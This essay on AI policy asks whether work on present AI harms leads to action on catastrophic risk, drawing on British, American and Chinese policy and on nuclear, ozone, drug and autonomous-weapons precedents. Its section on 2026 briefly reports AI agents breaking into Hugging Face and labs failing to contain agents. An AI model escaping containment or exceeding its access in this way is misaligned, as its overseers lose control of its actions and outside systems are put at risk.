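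The institute had expertise but no power to compel anyone. British negotiators asked companies for their model weights, but the companies refused. The officials dropped the request and concluded that they needed to stay on good terms with the companies to keep any access. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute had tested 16 models but had not yet proved that its tests made AI safer. Labour had won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues noted that it had not introduced them a year later.

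The institute's remit at first covered bias and misinformation as well as what Sunak called "the most extreme risks of all" (The Independent), and it had invited grant applications on bias (Fortune, 2025). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

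In a statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the institute's work had never centred on bias and that other teams in his department dealt with it. He also cited Bengio's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse. The institute gained a team to study crimes such as fraud and making child abuse images. It therefore continued to work on extreme risks, along with the present harms that concerned the police and the security services. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the growing focus on defence because the most advanced models could themselves bring security risks into military systems.

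### The summits move towards present uses

The international summits had started with extreme risk as well. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI "poses significant risks" and singled out frontier models. They also commissioned a regular scientific report, chaired by Bengio.

Six months later, in Seoul, governments treated innovation and inclusion as equal in importance to safety. They also persuaded leading companies to promise frameworks for keeping the risks of their most capable models tolerable. Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

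France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public uses of AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. China signed the final declaration, but Britain and the United States did not. India named the next meeting, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

Under the near-term-first strategy, governments would start with present uses of AI and move on to catastrophic risk. The summits instead moved from catastrophic risk to present uses within eighteen months, because each host could choose its own theme and most countries that joined later had more to gain from using AI than from supervising a few American and Chinese companies. Raising catastrophic risk directly can get it onto an agenda quickly, but other subjects can displace it in as little time.

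### The United States: one order, two origins

American policy in 2022 looked like the first step of the near-term-first strategy. That October, the White House science office published the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a person instead of an automated system.

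A year later President Biden's executive order covered privacy, discrimination and disruption to work, as well as reports on the most powerful models, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The order combined requests from the Blueprint's supporters with requests from people worried about frontier models, and neither set had grown out of the other. It built on voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made in 2023, which included testing models for biological and cyber risks before release, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Biden used a defence statute for the compulsory part.

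The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, offers better evidence for the strategy. It tested face recognition software for racial differences in 2019 and published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The Biden administration later put its new AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute therefore began in an agency that had experience with near-term concerns, a reputation for neutrality and working relationships with industry. But NIST could give it little money, and the British institute's budget was about ten times as large.

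In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. The centre continued testing models. In May 2026 it announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release, according to EY. The institute had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

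### State laws that name catastrophe

While federal officials were dropping the word "safety", two large states passed laws on catastrophic risk. California's governor vetoed a bill co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety in 2024, then signed a lighter one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

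New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. It has similar aims but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

California's legislators sent the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although the state already had a privacy agency that would have been the obvious choice if the law had grown out of work on near-term AI concerns. New York did use an existing regulator, putting its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services. But campaigners had argued for both laws by talking openly about catastrophe, so the state laws are stronger evidence for the direct approach than anything Congress or the White House had produced by then.

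### What the 2026 incidents changed

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. His officials had shelved an earlier draft after people in the White House and the industry worried that it would slow innovation. By the time of the order, the administration was already alarmed by how much the newest models could help hackers, as its use of export controls against Anthropic that month showed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face weeks after the order, so that break-in cannot have caused it.

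Disclosures followed quickly, and by late August OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on American policy, said the issues had "moved from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks".

Members of Congress had already circulated a 269-page discussion draft on AI in early June. On 23 July, within days of learning about the Hugging Face break-in, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER bill. The bill would require developers of the largest models to report certain incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days allowed in the draft. They would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it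 causes death or injury.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model, including one that a company uses only internally, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, this would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. But the office that receives the reports could not demand documents or testimony, and the bill gives it no funding. The bill would also replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

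The bill was drafted before the break-in, so the incident did not prompt it. The incident probably made the bill stricter and gave its sponsors a much better argument. In July, a legislator could point to a company that had suffered a loss of control, rather than having to explain what the term meant, as would have been necessary in May.

The White House's response came on 29 September, when leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes this as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists what the companies accepted:

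- internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and alignment, and block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an outside auditor to check them
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and the auditor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. According to Deutscher, the White House said the companies' representatives would meet regularly to set safety standards.

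None of the four commitments addresses bias or privacy. The incidents drew the attention of a president who had revoked the previous order on frontier models to the risk of losing control of AI, and no agency responsible for present harms had to raise the issue. The EU responded to the same incidents by investigating under binding rules, while the American administration chose self-regulation even though it had a bill before Congress.

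### China: the same regulator, a wider list of dangers

China regulated AI's present effects earlier and in more detail than Britain or the United States. Three sets of rules, all led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. The first required companies to register influential recommendation algorithms and to let users switch recommendations off. It also limited unfair pricing and the pressure that delivery apps put on their couriers. The second required companies to label synthetic media. The third required generative AI services for the public to respect "core socialist values", and the more influential ones to pass a security assessment. The regulator's main aim was to control information, though it also wanted to protect consumers and workers.

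Loss of control appeared in official guidance soon afterwards. In September 2024, a standards body that works with the regulator published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which mentioned that AI might one day escape human control. A year later, the framework's second version made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. According to China Daily (2025), the law professor Hong Yanqing wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival, and another commentator made a similar point on the regulator's website.

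This is roughly how the near-term-first strategy is supposed to work. One network of officials and experts started with present harms, built up rules and technical standards, and then added catastrophic risk without giving up its first concerns. The path from present harms to catastrophic risk is less clear in Britain and the United States.

Chinese regulators also had an advantage that American ones lack, because the party already defines security very broadly and no independent court was likely to rule that runaway AI fell outside their mandate. They have a suitable tool, since they can assess models before public release, but at present that assessment mostly catches forbidden content. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, which leaves the same gap as the EU's exemption for research.

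It is less clear how far the widening has gone in practice. The framework is guidance, not law, though Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) compares the second version to an instruction manual and describes the first as more of a declaration. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The Obama White House reasoned similarly in 2016.

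Other people in China were also pressing the issue. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how leading experts created the country's counterpart to a safety institute and launched it at the Paris summit. Around the same time, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, the government mentioned AI safety in plans for public safety and emergencies. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) had already reported that Beijing was giving the subject higher priority, but tying it to competition with other countries. Geopolitechs attributes the second framework to new risks from a year of technical progress.

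China is therefore the clearest case of widening among the three, but it has two limits as a model. Nobody is known to have planned the widening in the way Moës and Brown recommended, and the near-term concern that contributed most to building the institutions was political control of speech, which few supporters of the strategy would want to promote.

### Barnett's argument that governments respond to capability

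In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett inferred from the timing of government action that governments were reacting mainly to impressive language models and not to a special push by campaigners. His explanation makes all this preparation look less important. He thought that people who feared AI had long assumed an "inattentive humanity", which would ignore the danger unless they intervened. Yet in a single year there had been an American executive order, a British summit, a congressional hearing and statements from hundreds of scientists, at a time when AI had done little harm and had tiny economic effects.

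Barnett expected this to continue because people often plan ahead and listen to experts, and because AI's abilities would grow in plain view over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate how models fail. Not wanting AI to kill everyone is also a natural concern that needs no special philosophy. He estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

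He argued that if regulation is likely anyway, advocates should focus on making it good. As a warning, he cited a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when nobody infringed a copyright. Some people blame the law for discouraging research on cryptography. He also accepted that governments might miss the hardest problems.

Barnett's argument counts against both years of work on bias and open letters as ways of getting attention, because it implies that governments would have come to care about catastrophe without them. Experienced advisers could still improve the rules once governments began to write them, as some did in Brussels.

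But Barnett's evidence for public attention included the pause letter and the extinction statement, which were themselves advocacy. In Britain, the new models gave campaigners an audience, and the campaigners then changed what the government did, so it is hard to credit either the models or the campaigners alone.

The events of 2025 are a bigger problem for Barnett's claim. If capability alone drove policy, policy should have become steadily stricter. But while models kept improving that year, Trump revoked Biden's order, two governments took "safety" out of their institutes' names and the Paris summit turned to investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) presents the growth of institutions from 2023 to 2025 as a sign that fear of losing control drives state policy, but it also leaves out this retreat. A narrower version of Barnett's claim fits better: governments act when a new ability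 causes, or plainly threatens, a harm they already recognise, such as hacking in 2026.

### Four explanations compared

| Explanation | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term institutions | A commitment in the 2021 strategy, with little follow-up | NIST housed the testing institute | Standards body linked to the internet regulator added loss of control |
| National security | Intelligence officials advised the taskforce from 2023 | Security became the reason for continued testing | Emergency plans mentioned AI safety |
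| Shocks | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | ChatGPT, then the break-ins of 2026 | Technical progress between the two frameworks |
| Direct advocacy | Open letters and the Downing Street meeting | Campaigns for state laws | Leading experts founded a safety association |

All four explanations have some support in every country, so the useful evidence comes from moments when one factor changed and the others mostly did not. Britain had the same institutions for near-term AI concerns in June 2023 as in March, so they are a poor explanation for its change of policy. In the United States, the president who ended one set of reporting duties in 2025 hosted a safety accord twenty months later, after a summer of break-ins. Shocks and advocacy explain the timing in those two countries much better than earlier work on bias or privacy.

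National security seems to explain which institutions lasted. The British and American institutes both survived a change of governing party by presenting their work as protection against weapons, crime and hacking. The near-term-first strategy would have led an adviser to join Britain's data-ethics centre in 2018, but by 2023 the government's work on catastrophic risk was at the taskforce, whose advisory board included people from cybersecurity.

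That protection has a drawback for people worried about loss of control. Security officials readily fund tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a bank, but a model that misleads its developer is harder to fit into their work, at least until it hacks into an outside computer.

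## Precedents from nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, medicines and autonomous weapons

Governments have been dealing with highly capable AI for only a few years, so evidence on whether action on a small, visible harm leads to action on a larger danger has to come from older technologies. For nuclear testing, the ozone layer and American medicines, a narrow first law or treaty was followed by others over several decades. Autonomous weapons are different because some people who feared advanced AI took up the subject partly to create a precedent.

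### Fallout and the test ban

The visible harm from nuclear testing was fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air explosions scatter over a wide area. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) recounts that American tests in the Pacific in 1954 spread ash over seven thousand square miles and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959, strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was turning up in wheat and milk.

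Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so growing children build it into their bones and teeth. In December 1958 a committee of scientists and residents in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's milk teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published the first results in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born as nuclear testing increased during the 1950s.

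Campaigners against testing talked about more than fallout. The most important American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), announced itself in 1957 with an advertisement about "a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed". Speakers at its 1960 rally in New York called for an end to the arms race. But some of SANE's best material was about fallout, including an advertisement in which Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous children's doctor, frowned at a young girl. By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to testing then in effect.

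In November 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked SANE's co-chair, Norman Cousins, to assure the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that Kennedy wanted a test ban. Cousins travelled between the two men and helped to write the speech in which Kennedy announced new talks, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, attributed the treaty to "persistent pressure".

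The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground because the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would require.

### Two readings of the 1963 treaty

On the favourable reading, the treaty showed that the superpowers could agree on something and was the first step in a long process. By 1975, 106 countries had signed the test ban and 99 had signed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers had also agreed to keep these weapons out of space and off the ocean floor. In 1972 the first strategic arms agreements (SALT I) limited American and Soviet missile defences and put a five-year cap on missile launchers. The essay *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) calls the 1963 treaty a turning point in world history, but accepts that public pressure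 declined once people stopped worrying about fallout.

Boyer gives much more weight to that decline. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, and the subject soon dropped off the list. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 people turned up in the spring of 1964.

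Both superpowers learned to test underground, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. It also developed missiles that could each carry several separately aimed warheads, which SALT I did not restrict. The physicist Bernard Feld said in 1975 that the test ban may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

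Boyer suggests several reasons for the public's loss of interest:

- Treaties gave an impression of progress, and relations with the Soviet Union really had improved.
- Without tests in the open air, people no longer saw or heard much about the weapons.
- Officials promoted nuclear power so enthusiastically that a hopeful picture of the atom competed with the frightening one.
- Nuclear strategy had become so technical that ordinary citizens could hardly follow it.

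The treaty contributed directly to the first two, but it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to it. The treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis and during a general thaw, so fear of war would probably have fallen anyway. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning, and the Vietnam War soon gave others a more urgent cause. Boyer's comparison of test numbers is also a little unfair to the treaty, because the superpowers had stopped testing for almost three of the five years before it.

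It is also not clear that campaigners gave up anything better. A complete ban was not on offer in 1963, and without the partial ban the superpowers might have kept testing in the atmosphere. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

The case does show a weakness in the near-term-first strategy. By moving tests underground, governments removed the fallout, which was the part of the problem parents could see, without giving up any bombs. An AI company can likewise correct a biased hiring tool or stop a chatbot from insulting people while training a much more capable model. Such fixes may satisfy the public without reducing the larger danger. A requirement to let outsiders examine every powerful model is less prone to this problem, because a company cannot comply by fixing one visible fault.

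### From the ozone layer to the climate

The ozone treaties are the best historical example of widening. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The public worried most about skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. American interest then faded for several years while other uses of the gases grew.

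In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to reduce CFCs by any particular amount. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The protocol was designed to be easy to strengthen. Its members can speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and the decision binds every member without a new round of ratification. They used this procedure in 1990 to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

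Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but do warm the planet. One common type traps about 1,400 times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius, two island states threatened by rising seas, proposed using the Montreal Protocol to control HFCs. India and China objected that an ozone treaty was the wrong place for a climate problem. After seven years of argument, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. It requires most countries to cut HFCs by at least 80 per cent by the late 2040s, which could avoid an estimated 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century.

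Governments had built the ozone treaty for one danger and then used it against part of a larger one, climate change. The treaty already had a secretariat, technical panels that knew the refrigeration industry and a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, so its members did not have to create these for HFCs. The early text of the Vienna Convention also helped a little, because it counted changes in climate among the harms it covered.

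But governments didn't learn to care about the climate by working on ozone. They had signed a climate treaty in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 already listed HFCs. The people who promoted the Kigali Amendment wanted a more effective way to address a problem that governments had long recognised. The Montreal Protocol had also helped to create the HFC problem, which gave its members an unusually good reason to deal with it. The amendment covers only a small share of warming, and no one has managed to use the Montreal Protocol to limit carbon dioxide from coal and oil.

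Observers still disagree about how much of the original success came from the treaty's design and how much from favourable circumstances. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in support of international limits in 1986, when it had reason to think it could sell the substitutes. The most capable AI models also come from a few developers, but these developers have no safer product that customers would accept in place of a better model.

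The early history of the ozone case also fits the direct approach rather well. Molina and Rowland openly described a global danger that nobody had yet observed, and the United States banned CFC spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

### American drug law, 1906 to 1962

American drug regulation began by requiring honest labels. In the early twentieth century, companies sold medicines that contained undisclosed alcohol, opium or cocaine, and journalists exposed them along with filthy conditions in food factories. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded products and required companies to declare certain dangerous ingredients, but it did not require them to show that a medicine was safe. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims that a medicine could cure a disease, so Congress amended it the following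 year.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down the remaining bottles, but its best legal ground for seizing them was that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product had none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA might have had no legal ground to seize it.

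Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933, and it passed one within a year of the deaths. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. They could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

The next reform began in December 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired a subcommittee on monopolies, opened hearings on why medicines cost so much. In 1961 he introduced a bill that would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors after three years. It also required proof that drugs worked, partly because patients were wasting money on drugs that didn't. By the summer of 1962 other senators had removed most of what he wanted.

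Then the thalidomide scandal reached the United States. Doctors in other countries had given the sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the American market. Each time she told the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, the 60-day review period restarted. Congress revived the bill and passed it unanimously that autumn. It required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, wait for the FDA's approval before selling it, and obtain patients' consent to trials.

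The FDA's history strongly supports one part of the near-term-first strategy. In 1938, lawmakers concerned about a poisonous solvent created a review that later stopped a drug with an entirely different danger. Kelsey needed only the existing mandate and the determination to use it. But Congress had to pass new laws to give the agency new duties, and both times it acted only after a disaster.

The thalidomide scandal gave Kefauver's bill enough support to pass, but as a law about a different problem from the one he set out to solve. The law left out his patent provisions, and Congress didn't allow Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices until 2022, sixty years later. This should worry people who care about present harms for their own sake. Thalidomide was also an odd argument for the new test of effectiveness, since it did help people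 sleep and the 1938 Act already covered harmful side effects. Economists have argued ever since about whether the 1962 law kept more useless drugs or more useful ones from patients.

### Three cases about unity among experts

Stix and Maas supported their case for cooperation between the near-term and long-term camps with three other episodes.

In nanotechnology, the chemist Richard Smalley and the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2003 about whether anyone could build tiny machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. The press turned this into a simple quarrel between two sides. Stix and Maas think that, as a result, the field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing nanotechnology responsibly.

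Their second case is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists worried that it might create new infectious diseases, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on common safety standards. Stix and Maas credit the meeting with starting a well-informed public debate. But the organisers made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons off the agenda.

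In the 1950s and 1960s a network of technical and social scientists came to believe that defences against ballistic missiles would make nuclear war more likely, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. The network's members agreed on specific policies, talked to officials and kept in touch with Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit them with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited these defences.

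All three cases bear on whether experts have more influence when they agree. They offer little evidence on whether experts can start with a minor problem and lead governments to a major one. The Asilomar biologists did not do this, and the missile experts talked about nuclear war from the beginning.

The missile case qualifies Boyer's pessimism. The scientists did much of their work after 1963, when most Americans had stopped thinking about nuclear weapons. In 1967 one of them, Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, remarked on how little the public seemed to care about missile defence. A small group with good access to officials could evidently still achieve something without public interest, though the 1972 agreements did not restrict the most dangerous new weapons.

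### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that governing them would be both a dry run and a precedent for governing AGI. He listed these parallels:

- Countries or companies could easily fall into a race, and the race would be dangerous.
- Armed forces might become involved in AGI and are certain to be involved in weapons.
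- National governments are likely to take part in AGI and certain to take part in weapons.
- Both subjects involve secrets and information that is dangerous to publish.
- Both raise hard questions about who is responsible for what a machine does.
- People may be unable to predict or control the systems.
- Early versions are dangerous because they work badly, and later ones because they work well.

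Aguirre thought the institutions for governing AGI were unlikely to appear quickly or without precursors. Other international bodies were already discussing AI, but they usually left out military matters to make agreement easier. Their members therefore got no practice with the conflicts of national interest that would dominate the worst kind of race to AGI. He also believed success would be easiest on autonomous weapons, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them and few companies yet had much money at stake.

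He was also concerned about the weapons themselves. He feared that cheap armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, and that fast-reacting machines could start a war by accident. Suppose that using machines in place of soldiers would save N lives in a war, but would raise the probability of a nuclear war that kills M people by *d*. On average, the machines cause more deaths than they prevent if *d* × M is greater than N. If N is 10,000 and M is one billion, *d* only has to exceed one in 100,000. A person who accepts these numbers has good reason to want a treaty even if nobody learns anything about AGI from it.

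Several readers who shared Aguirre's concern about AGI were unconvinced by the analogy. One thought companies might well develop AGI for science or commercial services, in which case a treaty about warfare would be the wrong instrument. Aguirre agreed this was possible and said civilian bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would then matter more. He wanted to prepare for both possibilities.

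The same reader doubted that anyone could draw a workable line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. A rule that keeps a human "in the loop" achieves little if an officer just presses "confirm" every time the computer suggests a target. Aguirre replied that experts had come up with good ideas once they met to discuss the problem. That is encouraging, but it doesn't answer the objection that campaigners should have a workable rule before they ask governments to adopt one.

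This reader also feared that governments would use up goodwill on a weapons treaty and have less left for AGI. Another reader thought that advocates who pressed for a bad rule on weapons would lose the trust they needed for later work on AGI. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was in fixed supply, and expected one agreement to make the next easier. The ozone treaties support his view, but the years after the test ban suggest that success can also lead people to stop asking for further agreements.

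A third critic thought that if the eventual aim is to develop AGI safely, armed forces might learn more by building reliable autonomous systems than by giving them up under a ban. Aguirre answered that nobody was seriously proposing to ban every kind, so armed forces would still have many systems to practise on. His institute mainly wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that kill people, and he thought defences against missiles should generally remain legal.

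The same critic asked whether the world had learned anything useful for AGI from the 1997 treaty against landmines. Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a model. That convention is a mixed model, since it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

The most accurate prediction in the exchange was that autonomous weapons looked like an easy subject but would become harder as armies found them more useful. The same has since happened with landmines. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, withdrew from the landmine treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them want the weapons again.

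### The weapons talks in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they again failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued informally to get around this (Stanciuc, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating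 them (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Under the delegates' compromise, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia had refused to accept even the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that watches over the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called it "an empty agreement".

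The talks on autonomous weapons have so far produced no treaty that could serve as a precedent. Participants may still have learned something useful for anyone proposing a similar forum for AGI. They have seen that a few military powers can block a treaty in a forum that requires consensus, even when a majority of governments, the United Nations secretary-general and the Red Cross support one. The landmine campaigners avoided this problem by negotiating outside that forum, but the United States, Russia and China never joined their treaty. An agreement on AGI without the United States and China would leave out the countries with the leading developers.

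Aguirre had also expected agreement on weapons to be easier than agreement on AGI, but the reverse was true of non-binding statements. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023, without an earlier treaty on autonomous weapons to use as a model. The declaration committed them to very little, so it doesn't prove that a binding agreement on AGI would be easier than one on weapons. But governments were able to start discussing the more distant problem before they had settled the nearer one.

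### The intervals between laws, and the choice of examples

Measuring the time between each narrow measure and a wider one gives a rough idea of how fast the strategy might work.

| Earlier measure | Wider measure | Interval | What brought about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labelling, 1906 | Proof of safety before sale, 1938 | 32 years | Deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide |
| Proof of safety, 1938 | Proof of effectiveness, 1962 | 24 years | The thalidomide scandal |
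| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | SALT I limits on missiles, 1972 | 9 years | Détente and the cost of the arms race |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kigali Amendment, 2016 | 29 years | Separate concern about the climate |

Three of the four intervals are longer than twenty years, which is too long for people who expect AGI within five. Governments moved much faster when a disaster coincided with a bill already before them, as in 1938 and 1962. The rapid spread of systems such as ChatGPT had a similar effect on the EU's AI bill, without any disaster. An adviser with little time may therefore do better to have a good bill ready than to rely on an old law being expanded.

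The earlier measures mostly provided staff, legal text or a place to meet, while the motive for going further came from elsewhere. Agreement was also easier because the most powerful parties could accept the result. The superpowers could keep testing nuclear weapons underground, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The countries that lead in autonomous weapons have seen no comparable advantage in a treaty.

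Any such pattern depends on which cases people choose to look at, and advocates tend to remember the ones that ended well. The essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends early victories for AI safety, even if they achieve little, because they build momentum. It responds to the objection that small wins reduce the pressure for larger ones by saying that the history of climate policy and "other successful movements" does not support this. But a list of successful movements would leave out those that collapsed after a small win, such as the American campaign against nuclear weapons, which shrank quickly after 1963.

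Suppose governments passed forty narrow laws on new technologies, and six of them later led to action on a larger danger. A historian who looks only for such cases will find the six and may conclude that narrow laws usually lead to broader action, when only 15 per cent did. Critics can make the opposite mistake by citing only the test ban. Stix and Maas did better than most by including a failure, nanotechnology, but three cases are too few to show how often unity helps.

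A fairer test would pick the cases before looking at how they turned out. Researchers could, for example, follow every American law from the 1970s on a new technology for fifty years. The Clean Air Act would be in that sample but would be hard to classify, because it grew to cover greenhouse gases and the government then repealed the finding that this coverage depended on.

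## Whether concern about present harms spreads to catastrophic risk

The near-term-first strategy often assumes that someone who comes to worry about a present AI harm is then more likely to worry about catastrophic risk and to support action on it. Laws and treaties show what governments did, but not whether people who supported a narrow measure became more willing to support a wider one. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology founder calls the assumption a wager and gives the example of a parent who starts by worrying about AI companions. The parent may come to understand why nobody can make the companions completely safe for children, and then see what that implies for other AI systems.

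Suppose a father finds that a chatbot has been encouraging his daughter to skip meals, and he signs a petition for safety tests on chatbots. A year later, a campaigner asks him to support a law on loss of control of AI. His concern may have spread because he no longer trusts AI companies, and he may agree more readily than he would have before. The two concerns may instead compete, because worrying about chatbots leaves him no attention for other AI risks. Or the legislature may have passed a chatbot law in the meantime, and he may be satisfied that somebody is dealing with AI.

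### An experiment in the opposite direction

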